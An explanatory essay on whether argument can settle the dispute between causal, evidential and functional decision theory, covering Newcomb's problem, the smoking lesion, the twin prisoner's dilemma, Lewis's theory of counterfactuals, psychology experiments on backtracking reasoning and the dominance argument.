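# Can argument settle the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory?

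## What do causal, evidential and functional decision theory disagree about?

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the results of the options are uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Most philosophers in the field accept some version of this rule, but since about 1970 they have disagreed over which probabilities to use.

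Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the best expected outcome, using ordinary probabilities conditional on her performing it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) notes that neither theory has persuaded enough of its critics to become the consensus. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, including in the mind of someone predicting her.

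For most choices, the three theories give the same answer. They agree about whether someone should salt her soup, for example, because everything that varies with her choice does so because of it. The theories disagree when something correlates with the choice but isn't caused by it. The usual example is a prediction of the choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this problem in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Before leaving, a predictor with an excellent record guessed which she would do and put the million in box B if and only if the guess was one-boxing.

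Both choices can seem right. Nearly everyone who takes only B leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000. But the million is already either in B or not, and either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares, borrowing from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write all three theories as the same sum. The value V of an act *a* is the utility U of each outcome *o*, weighted by the probability of *o* in the hypothetical case where the chooser does *a*. Only the way of building the hypothetical varies:

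EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × U(o)

FDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(output of the procedure = a)) × U(o)

The vertical bar means "given that". The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets a variable in a causal model directly, cutting it off from its usual causes. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, held that CDT and EDT agree about value but differ over the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this description to FDT.

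Now the numbers. Write *r* for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given whichever act the chooser performs, and let *r* be 0.99. Dollars stand in for utility. A follower of EDT treats each act as a piece of news and works out what she could expect on hearing it:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

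So she one-boxes. (The 2017 paper prints $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing figure. That is a slip, since the same quantity appears as $990,000 in its sum for FDT.) The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. One-boxing comes out ahead under EDT whenever

r × 1,000,000 > r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the condition is 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the large prize is a thousand times the small one.

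A follower of CDT holds the contents of box B fixed. Let *p* be her probability that B is full. Her act cannot change it, so the same *p* goes into both sums:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, and the calculation doesn't use *r*. Under FDT, if the output of the procedure changes, the prediction changes too. So the probability that B is full is 0.99 if the procedure outputs one-boxing and 0.01 if it outputs two-boxing, and the totals are the same as EDT's.

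The disagreement between CDT and EDT is narrower than these figures suggest. Suppose a chooser is almost certain that she will two-box. She expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so her *p* is about 0.01, and CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at about $11,000. The theories therefore give the same figure for what she expects to receive. They differ on the value of one-boxing, which she doesn't expect to do. Its value is about $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

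### One graph, three ways of using it

The same point shows up in a causal graph with four nodes: the chooser's decision procedure, the prediction, the act, and the money. One arrow runs from the procedure to the prediction, because the predictor studied how the chooser thinks, and another runs from the procedure to the act. Arrows also run to the money from the prediction, which settles what is in B, and from the act. No arrow joins the prediction and the act, which match because the procedure is a common source of both.

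CDT evaluates one-boxing by setting the act to "one box" and erasing the arrow leading into it. It then updates whatever is downstream of the act, which here is only the money. The procedure and the prediction stay as they were, which is why *p* did not change.

Under FDT, we evaluate one-boxing by instead setting the procedure's output to "one box". Both arrows out of the procedure remain in place, so the act changes and, allowing for the predictor's one per cent error rate, so does the prediction.

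EDT evaluates one-boxing by supposing only that we learn the act was "one box", without setting any variable or erasing any arrow. We can then infer back along one arrow from the act to the procedure, and forward along the other from the procedure to the prediction. In this problem, that gives the same 0.99 as FDT.

In this diagram, FDT looks like CDT moved one node upstream, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it a cousin of CDT. But the top node has to be a physical fact for CDT, the chooser's predisposition (a state of her brain), whereas for FDT it has to be a mathematical fact about what a certain function returns for a certain input.

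Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation this requires subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe each work out 6288 + 1048, and both show 7336, though neither causes the other to do so. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the chooser plays the role of the second calculator, because it is good enough to give the same answer as the chooser.

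A follower of FDT who knows herself will be 99% sure that B is full, yet she still takes only B. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure returning "two boxes". The predictor's model would then return "two boxes" as well, and B would probably be empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the function that produces it stays the same. She does not believe that any signal travels back in time.

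The predictor's accuracy alone therefore determines what EDT recommends, but not what FDT recommends. In an example from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the predictor ignores people's reasoning and goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The prediction may be quite reliable, but it no longer depends on the chooser's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT still recommends one-boxing, as long as the choice is evidence about the prediction. MacAskill counts this against FDT, since the original appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor works. The example also shows that EDT and FDT can disagree within Newcomb's problem itself, with *r* unchanged.

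FDT also lacks a full account of what would follow if a function returned a different output. Logic fixes what a function returns for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, such as that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Pearl has an account of how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has a matching account for graphs that contain logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they regard it as a technical difficulty and note that mathematicians reason about unproved claims all the time. Levinstein and Soares also grant that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the 2017 paper, criticizes FDT for the same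 gap in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The gap matters little in the textbook problems, because everyone can see what the prediction would be.

### Which counterfactual, or none

CDT and FDT both evaluate options using counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if something, here one's choice, were different. EDT instead uses probabilities conditional on each option, calculated the same way one updates on evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and picking up a $100 bill. Given that a sensible person picked up the $1, she probably had a reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to pick up the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply be $99 poorer.

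Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, states CDT in just these terms: do whatever would most likely bring about good outcomes were you to do it. Formally, the probabilities in the sum are the chooser's own, "imaged" on the act. A small example shows how imaging differs from conditioning. Suppose a chooser thinks it equally likely that she will take one box or two, and trusts the predictor at 0.99. She then has four possibilities in view:

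- one box, and B full: 0.495
- one box, and B empty: 0.005
- two boxes, and B full: 0.005
- two boxes, and B empty: 0.495

She conditions on one-boxing by removing the two-boxing cases and scaling up the rest. The chance that B is full becomes 0.495 out of 0.5, or 0.99. To image on one-boxing, she instead moves the probability of each two-boxing case to the most similar one-boxing case, which for a follower of CDT is the one with the same contents in B. The 0.495 on "two boxes, B empty" moves to "one box, B empty", and the chance that B is full becomes 0.5. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, the usual $1,000 more.

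CDT and EDT disagree about whether to use counterfactuals, while CDT and FDT disagree about which counterfactual to use. CDT's counterfactual changes the act and holds the prediction fixed. FDT's changes the result of the decision procedure everywhere it runs, so an earlier event such as the prediction can vary with the choice. In this respect it resembles "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which the past differs so as to account for the supposed change. MacAskill suspects that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT.

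### The smoking lesion and the exact twin

In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser, avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot find out whether she has the lesion.

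Gibbard and Harper saw that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. Cancer corresponds to the empty box, and smoking to the sure $1,000. If smoking correlates with the lesion as strongly as two-boxing did with a two-boxer's disposition, a follower of EDT again compares $990,000 for refraining with $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. A follower of CDT smokes, because her act again adds the small prize without affecting the large one. A follower of FDT smokes too. The lesion does not compute or model her decision, so setting her decision procedure's output to "smoke" does not change her chance of cancer.

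Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by pointing out that the lesion and the predictor differ even in purely causal terms. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take only box B, since it raises her chance of getting a million dollars. But she would refuse a binding commitment to refrain from smoking, even before the cancer spreads, since it would cost her $1,000 and do nothing for her health.

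The smoking lesion is still a poor test of EDT. The lesion influences the choice by causing a craving, and a chooser who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence. This argument, Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", leads to a form of EDT that recommends smoking, and also taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works here. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to fear. They call the problem "badly confused" and say they discuss it only for its historical importance.

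In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, the chooser and her twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this too has the structure of Newcomb's problem, although it has no predictor. The twin's choice takes the place of the contents of box B.

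A follower of CDT defects because she cannot affect what her twin does, and defecting adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT cooperates because her choice is conclusive evidence of her twin's, so she expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because she holds that she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning and that its result determines both choices. It matters here that FDT's top node is a mathematical fact, because the twin has not examined anyone, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem had examined the chooser.

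| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (r = 0.99, predictor models the chooser) | take both boxes | take box B only | take box B only |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain (smoke, on the tickle defence) | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

No two of the theories agree on every case. FDT agrees with EDT when another system carries out or models the chooser's reasoning, and with CDT when the correlation comes from a lesion.

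### Soares's claim

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was already tracing the problem to counterfactuals in an exchange MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). His correspondent proposed that people's decision theories are not wrong, and that people simply fail to formalise problems containing very good predictors. Soares held that anyone who speaks of a "best response" already presupposes some notion of counterfactuals, and that the question is how to set those up.

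He went further in 2021, in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill's critique posted on the forum LessWrong by a user called Heighn. Most of the discussion was about MacAskill's case Bomb, in which the chooser faces two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box, and Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times predicted that the chooser would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. Heighn, following FDT, defended taking Left on the grounds that a chooser whose procedure returns "Left" will almost never find a bomb there.

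Another commenter, Said Achmiz, would have none of this. The case puts a bomb in Left, he argued, so taking Left means burning to death. Soares objected that the description was incomplete and stated consequences of his actions as if they were facts. Achmiz answered that the chooser does see a bomb, that the question is what to do then, and that burning to death is, given the scenario, a fact about taking Left. It was to this that Soares was replying. He told Achmiz that the two of them disagreed about how to evaluate counterfactuals, and that there are two theories of how to do it, each consistent in itself and each contradicting the other. He then made three claims:

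1. No argument will move a follower of either theory. We can be "pretty confident", he wrote, that there is "no argument a CDT agent can hear" that would make it wish to adopt FDT's counterfactuals, and the same holds in the other direction.
2. Human beings have both intuitions. He offered to supply other problems that would bring out the opposite one.
3. Something other than argument of this kind therefore has to arbitrate the conflict.

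Achmiz said he was not familiar with the two theories and asked for an explanation. Soares referred him to the 2017 paper and the forum's older discussions.

The comment does not mention EDT. The claim about arguments would need rewording to cover it, because an argument would have to persuade a follower of EDT to want counterfactuals at all, not just to exchange one kind for another.

What Soares says about agents is also in some tension with what he says about people. His claim about arguments concerns an agent who uses one theory's counterfactuals to weigh everything, presumably including the benefits of changing her mind. If people have both intuitions, they are not agents of that sort, and an argument that would not persuade a consistent follower of CDT might still persuade a person by drawing on an intuition she already has. If most people have only one of the two intuitions, the conflict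 is between camps rather than within each person, and Soares has a much weaker reason to expect anyone to feel the need for an arbiter.

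## Do people hold both readings of "if I had chosen otherwise"?

Philosophers of language described two ways of understanding a counterfactual decades before FDT existed, and psychologists have since measured how often people use each. Their work bears on Soares's claim that people have both intuitions, and on whether the intuitions conflict within each person or only between people.

### The quarrel of Jim and Jack

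In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis borrowed an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, generous as usual, would help him.

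On the ordinary reading, yesterday's events stay the same, Jim somehow overcomes his pride, and Jack refuses. On the backtracking reading, yesterday's events change to make sense of Jim's asking, and Jack helps. Lewis accepted each answer in its own context, because he thought counterfactuals are vague and context determines how to make them precise. He compared this to an old example about Caesar commanding in the Korean War. One can correctly say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together.

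Lewis also noticed that the backtracking reading doesn't last long. Someone may agree that Jack would help if Jim asked, and then, when the talk turns to whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, say that he doesn't, because Jack would turn him down. English also tends to mark backtracking, so "There would have to have been no quarrel" sounds more natural than "there would have been no quarrel". When a speaker offers a backtracking argument, listeners cooperate by switching to the reading on which it might be true, and they switch back when the argument is over.

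If Lewis was right, ordinary speakers have both readings available, which gives Soares some support. But the two readings don't contradict each other, any more than the two claims about Caesar do. They conflict only when someone has to use one of them to decide what to do.

### Why the past stays fixed by default

When people work out what would have happened, they normally rely on anything they know about the past. Lewis's example is a man who would be avenging a wrong done last year if he were acting differently now. People take for granted that the wrong would still have happened. Lewis also gives a practical reason for this habit, which he credits to Jonathan Bennett. If any change in the present could alter the whole of history, we would know far too little to tell which counterfactuals were true.

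Lewis wanted to explain the default, not just stipulate it. He used possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his analysis, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The implications depend on which similarities count.

His test case was Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. Take a world with deterministic laws, a button in perfect working order, and no nuclear war. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and the wire fails looks much more like the actual one than a world in ruins does. Kit Fine had raised this as an objection. Lewis answered it by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

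- World 1 matches actual history exactly until just before the press. Then a tiny violation of the laws occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, and the war follows.
- World 2 contains no violation at all. Because the laws are deterministic, its past has to differ all the way back.
- World 3 begins like World 1, but a second tiny violation stops the signal in the wire. Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and a click on a tape remain.
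- World 4 also begins like World 1, but a vast and varied set of violations then wipes out every trace, so that the future matches exactly too.

The ordinary judgement about Nixon is true only if World 1 counts as the most similar, and Lewis derived his weights from that requirement. The most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of law, which excludes World 4. The second is to maximize the extent of exact match in particular facts, which excludes World 2. The third is to avoid even small violations, which excludes World 3. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, however much people care about it.

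These weights don't mention past or future. On Lewis's account, the two differ because events leave many traces. One small violation is enough to depart from actual history, but returning to it takes a huge one, because all those traces have to be removed. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga objected that Lewis's analysis fails to give this result in many ordinary cases. After an irreversible process such as an egg cooking, a tiny change to the molecules can be enough to give the egg a different past, while everything later still matches actual history exactly.

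For decision theory, how Lewis chose his weights matters more than whether Elga's objection succeeds. He chose them to fit the judgements people ordinarily make, so they describe the default reading but give no separate reason for a chooser to rely on it. A one-boxer could accept the whole analysis and still ask why she should use the default reading when deliberating.

### The two readings in Newcomb's problem

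Suppose a chooser takes both boxes, finds B empty and leaves with $1,000. What would she have received if she had taken only B?

On the ordinary reading, the nearest world in which she chooses otherwise matches this one until just before her choice, so the predictor has already left B empty. A few neurons fire differently, she takes only B, and she gets nothing. Taking both boxes got her $1,000 more, so on this reading she was right to take both.

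On the backtracking reading, she would have to have been a different sort of chooser when the predictor studied her. The predictor would then probably have put the million in B, and she would have left with it. So two-boxing cost her $999,000. Terence Horgan used such backtracking counterfactuals to defend one-boxing.

Lewis allowed that the past might depend on the present in unusual circumstances, such as inside a time machine. Newcomb's problem gives no such reason to drop the default reading, which holds the past fixed. The predictor relies on evidence about the chooser that already exists, just as Jack's anger today comes from yesterday's quarrel.

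### What people do when they imagine a change

Psychologists often study backtracking with an example from Pearl. An officer signals to two marksmen, both fire, and a prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. They ask people whether the prisoner would still have died if the first marksman had not fired.

On Pearl's account, the supposition is an intervention on the first marksman alone. The officer still signals, the second marksman still fires, and the prisoner dies. Eric Hiddleston's 2005 theory instead makes the smallest change consistent with the causal laws. If the marksmen always obey, the officer can't have given the signal, so neither man fires and the prisoner lives. The two readings therefore give different answers even to a question about the future.

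In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) gave 238 students at the University of Texas an abstract version. Event A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D has occurred. Of the students who read the causal version, 80% thought that D would still have occurred without B, and 79% thought that A would have, so most held the past fixed when they imagined B absent. Other students read the same structure as bare conditionals ("If A then B"), and the figures fell to 57% and 36%. Sloman and Lagnado also reported this experiment in a longer 2005 paper.

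The wording mattered within causal stories too. Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University about a rocket in which component A makes component B operate. 68% said A would still operate if B "were not operating", and 89% said it would if B "were prevented from operating". Mentioning outside interference removed most of the remaining backtracking.

Other researchers found much more backtracking. In 2010, Lance Rips found that people's answers to backtracking questions depended on how common the causes were, how they combined and how reliably they worked. On Pearl's account, none of this should matter, because changing an effect never changes its causes. Rips and Brian Edwards then tested devices with the same structure as the firing squad. When asked what would have happened if one of the middle components "had not operated", almost everyone said that the other components would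 not have operated either. People backtracked less when the wording was "had failed", which suggests a fault inside the component.

Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado proposed in *Back on track* (2013) that the order of the questions explained part of the difference. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the final effect, D, before the initial cause, A. Rips and Edwards had let participants choose their own order, and the participants mostly worked from A to D. Gerstenberg and colleagues recruited 320 people online and asked each about a single device, half starting with A and half with D. The table counts the people whose answers all fitted one theory.

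| First question | Backtracked throughout | Kept the past fixed | Neither pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the cause (A) | 36 | 42 | 82 | 160 |
| About the effect (D) | 15 | 68 | 77 | 160 |

The two groups got the questions in different orders, so the difference between 36 and 15 suggests that about one person in eight backtracked throughout only because the question about the cause came first. Those people seem to have had both readings available, which supports Soares better than a split in opinion would.

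An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the shift directly. Forty people each answered 72 questions about eight devices. When asked to suppose that component B of one device had not operated, 24 of them backtracked throughout. When asked to suppose instead that component D had not operated, no more than 15 people gave the same set of answers. So at least nine people backtracked throughout for B but not for D. Some of them may only have switched to "might have operated", one of the permitted answers.

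### Two readings or one habit?

A single theory of counterfactuals can account for both kinds of answer. Lucas and Kemp, in *A Unified Theory of Counterfactuals* (2012), extended Pearl's account so that people can treat a supposition either as an intervention or as something they have observed, and their model fitted both Sloman and Lagnado's results and Rips's. The model still allows two readings of the question.

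In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), Navarre, Quillien and colleagues re-analysed the answers of the 320 people from 2013 and compared how well four models fit them. Two models used backtracking and two used Pearl's interventions. One model in each pair allowed people to carry their earlier answers forward as facts about the imagined situation. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, backtracking with this carry-over scored 502, backtracking without it 573, interventions with it 575, interventions without it 613, and random guessing 665. By the best model's estimate, people carried each earlier answer forward about two times in three.

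On this model, people always look for something that would explain the supposed change, but some go further back than others. Someone who first says that the prisoner would still have died must then suppose that the officer gave the signal and the first marksman ignored it. Someone who starts with the officer is freer to suppose that he never gave the signal. The first person has backtracked too, although she seems to leave the past alone. She has gone back only as far as the marksman's disobedience, a cause that nobody had mentioned.

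In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that a two-boxer explains her imagined one-boxing by a last-minute whim, while a one-boxer explains it by a different character. They would then disagree about how far back the imagined change begins, and the same person could easily move from one answer to the other. However, Navarre and colleagues had no new participants, and the devices had no minds to predict.

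### People's own choices

Someone deliberating about Newcomb's problem has to imagine acting differently, and she may think about changes in her own actions differently from changes in a machine. Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments on this in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009). In the first two, people chose according to the causal structure of a situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and outside interventions similarly.

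This finding has a philosophical counterpart. As Schwarz describes it, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that EDT and CDT do not disagree about rational choice. On their view, everyone should use conditional probabilities, and the disagreement is over whether to treat an act as an intervention. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains an intervention roughly as making yourself act by means that the other factors under consideration do not cause. Someone who sees her choice this way will not treat it as evidence about the prediction, so she will two-box.

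If most people think of their choices this way, we would expect most people to two-box. But in the best-known experiment, which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), 65% of the forty Princeton students one-boxed. The students had just played a long series of games on a computer, and were then told that a program had studied their choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 if the program had predicted that they would take only B, and nothing otherwise. They also read that 92% of earlier players who took only B had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both boxes. Taken at face value, these rates make one-boxing worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5.

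This doesn't show that they reasoned as FDT recommends. Followers of EDT and backtrackers would one-box here. It is less clear whether FDT recommends one-boxing, because the program worked from a pattern in the students' earlier choices and may not have modelled how they decide.

Hagmayer and Sloman discuss exceptions, including self-deception. An experiment that George Quattrone and Tversky published in 1984 closely resembles the smoking lesion problem. People held an arm in painfully cold water, and those who believed that tolerating it longer was a sign of a healthy heart tended to keep the arm in longer, although doing so does nothing for the heart. They chose an act for the good news it would bring, as EDT is often accused of recommending, and most of them denied that they had tried to.

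### Disagreement between people, and conflict within one

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem as well. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21% towards one-boxing. Many of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough to answer. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 39% for two-boxing and 31% for one-boxing.

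Soares's claim requires that individuals feel both intuitions, which these surveys don't measure. The same percentages could come from a profession in which each person feels only one intuition, or from one in which everyone feels both and narrowly favours one side. An undecided respondent may feel the pull of both arguments or of neither. Nozick's 1969 report favours separate camps. Nearly everyone he had asked found the answer obvious, but they divided about equally, and many thought the other half were being silly.

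Shafir and Tversky collected several answers from the same people. In the session that ended with Newcomb's problem, the students played the prisoner's dilemma against a series of supposed opponents. Each student met the same dilemma three times, spread out among other games, once knowing the opponent had defected, once knowing the opponent had cooperated, and once not knowing the opponent's choice. They cooperated 3% of the time in the first condition, 16% in the second, and 37% in the third. In a quarter of these sets of three, the student defected both times she knew the opponent's choice but cooperated when she did not know it.

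That looks like one person holding both views. When she knows what the opponent did, she takes the extra money, as CDT recommends, and when she doesn't know, she acts as if her choice could affect the opponent's. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people in this position act as if they could influence the other player without really believing it. But a consistent follower of EDT could behave the same way, so the pattern doesn't have to come from conflicting intuitions. Her cooperating may be evidence that someone like her has cooperated too, provided she doesn't already know what the opponent chose.

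A clearer test would give the same person Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who models her, and the prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin. Someone who one-boxed and then defected, or two-boxed and then cooperated, would not be following any one of the three theories in both problems. Pairing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion would be less useful, because someone who one-boxes and smokes may be following FDT. Among the students, 65% one-boxed and 37% cooperated, which hints that some of them would choose inconsistently even against a twin. The evidence is weak because their opponents were strangers.

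### Backtracking and FDT's reading

Evidence that people backtrack does not by itself show that they have an intuition for FDT. A backtracker asks what would have to have been different for her to choose otherwise, and she lets all of it vary, whether it is a brain lesion, her nationality or her upbringing. A follower of FDT varies only what depends on the output of her decision procedure, so she holds her upbringing fixed. Both readings let an earlier prediction vary with the choice, so the difference is easy to miss in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, though it shows up in other cases.

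| Imagined change | Ordinary reading | Backtracking reading | FDT's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other choice, where the predictor models the chooser | same prediction | different prediction | different prediction |
| Other choice, where the predictor goes by nationality | same prediction | probably a different prediction | same prediction |
| Refraining, in the smoking lesion | lesion as it was | probably no lesion | lesion as it was |
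| Different answer to a sum on one of two distant calculators | other calculator unchanged | other calculator probably unchanged | other calculator shows the new answer too |

In the middle two rows, the backtracking reading agrees with EDT (leaving the tickle defence aside), while FDT's reading agrees with the ordinary one. In the last row, someone who backtracks supposes a fault in the calculator that gave the odd answer, and has no reason to suppose a fault in the other calculator. A follower of FDT supposes that the sum itself comes out differently, which changes both answers. That is impossible, whereas the fault the backtracker supposes could have occurred.

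The firing squad case could in principle separate all three readings. Suppose that the two marksmen reason identically about whether to obey the signal. On the ordinary reading, if the first had not fired, the second still would have. On the backtracking reading, the officer would not have signalled. On FDT's reading, the officer would still have signalled, but neither man would have fired, because their shared reasoning would have led both to disobey. The components in Gerstenberg and colleagues' devices don't reason, so their experiment could not test for this pattern.

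### Is the FDT intuition native or learned?

Achmiz later asked LessWrong's readers which two theories of counterfactuals Soares had been referring to, what intuition went with each, and which problems brought out each intuition.

One commenter pictured a physical intervention as a demon taking over his body and making it act against his will. He pictured a logical intervention as being a different person, whose life history led to a different choice. He thought the first came more naturally, even in Newcomb's problem, and that people need thought experiments to get used to the second. But the second picture describes backtracking, since FDT keeps the chooser's history fixed. He came closer to FDT when he added that logical alternatives usually feel to him like worlds in which 2 + 2 = 3.

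Another commenter, who favoured FDT, explained its reading through the case of the bomb. Achmiz wondered whether anyone actually has the FDT intuition or whether people need to be reasoned into it. The commenter said he had wondered the same thing. He had to be reasoned into it himself, although the idea did eventually "click", and he doubted that anyone has it naturally.

These are a few remarks from people who chose to join a discussion, but they are some evidence, because both commenters were explaining FDT sympathetically and neither claimed to have started out with its intuition. Richard Jeffrey and others had puzzled over Newcomb's problem for decades before anyone proposed FDT, and people already felt drawn to one-boxing. The commenters had to learn a particular explanation of its appeal. Some writers doubt that intuitions about the problem track anything, and Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's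 Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, treats the puzzle as an illusion to explain away.

A more promising candidate for a native version in everyday life is what psychologists call the "voter's illusion", in which someone feels that if she stays at home on election day, others like her will too. She doesn't imagine a different past, and the others resemble her in how they decide, which is the kind of link that matters to FDT. But the example is also consistent with her only treating her choice as evidence about theirs, which would be an intuition for EDT.

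A third commenter rejected the contrast between native and learned intuitions. He argued that reasoning and training change intuition just as they change deliberate thought. Grandmasters learn their feel for chess, he said, yet one would beat him every time even with thirty seconds a side, when there is hardly time to calculate. Achmiz agreed to some extent but thought this missed the point, because Soares had written that humans "come equipped" with both intuitions. That is a stronger claim than that a person who becomes convinced of FDT will then find it intuitive. The commenter conceded that Achmiz was probably right.

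Soares doesn't need the stronger claim for people who have acquired both intuitions, since their conflict is real even if it began in adulthood. But without it he has no answer to someone like Achmiz, who reports only one intuition and feels no conflict that needs resolving. The chess comparison also leaves out that people trust a grandmaster's snap judgements because years of wins and losses have corrected them. A reader of thought experiments about predictors gets no such feedback, so her feeling that FDT has "clicked" may only reflect which arguments she has spent time with.

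## Can an argument move someone who already reasons by the other theory?

Soares claimed that no argument would make a follower of CDT want FDT's counterfactuals, or a follower of FDT want CDT's. We can test this by finding the premise that an opponent rejects in each side's main arguments. Expected-value calculations won't help. Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that one-boxers typically reject CDT's rule and two-boxers typically reject EDT's, so an argument that moves the debate forward has to rely on neither.

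### The dominance argument

Many two-boxers think they have such an argument. In Newcomb's problem, it runs like this:

1. Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. If it contains the million, the chooser would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only B.
3. If it is empty, she would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only B.
4. So, either way, she would get more by taking both.
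5. So she should take both.

The argument uses no probabilities, and everyone accepts the sums in steps 2 and 3. But the same pattern of reasoning can lead to a bad choice, as Spencer and Wells show with an example adapted from Joyce. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has excellent reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000. When she returns, the windshield will be either broken or intact, and either way she will be $10 better off if she didn't pay. By the dominance argument she should refuse, which would cost her $990 more than paying.

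She wrongly treats the state of the windshield as independent of what she does. The dominance argument therefore needs a further premise, that the contents of B are independent of the choice. Spencer and Wells call a state "causally act-independent" when the chooser knows that she has no causal influence over it, so that if it obtains, it would obtain whichever option she took. Under their principle of Causal Dominance, she must never choose an option if another is better in every such state. The contents of B are independent in this sense, unlike the state of the windshield.

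One-boxers agree that the choice has no causal influence on the contents of B, but they deny that this is enough to justify the dominance argument. A follower of EDT trusts a dominance argument only when each state has the same probability whichever act she chooses. Here the probabilities differ because her choice is evidence about the prediction, so she thinks the two-boxer is repeating the moviegoer's mistake. A follower of FDT accepts the argument only if the contents of B don't depend on what her decision procedure returns. She therefore takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, but rejects the argument if the predictor models her reasoning.

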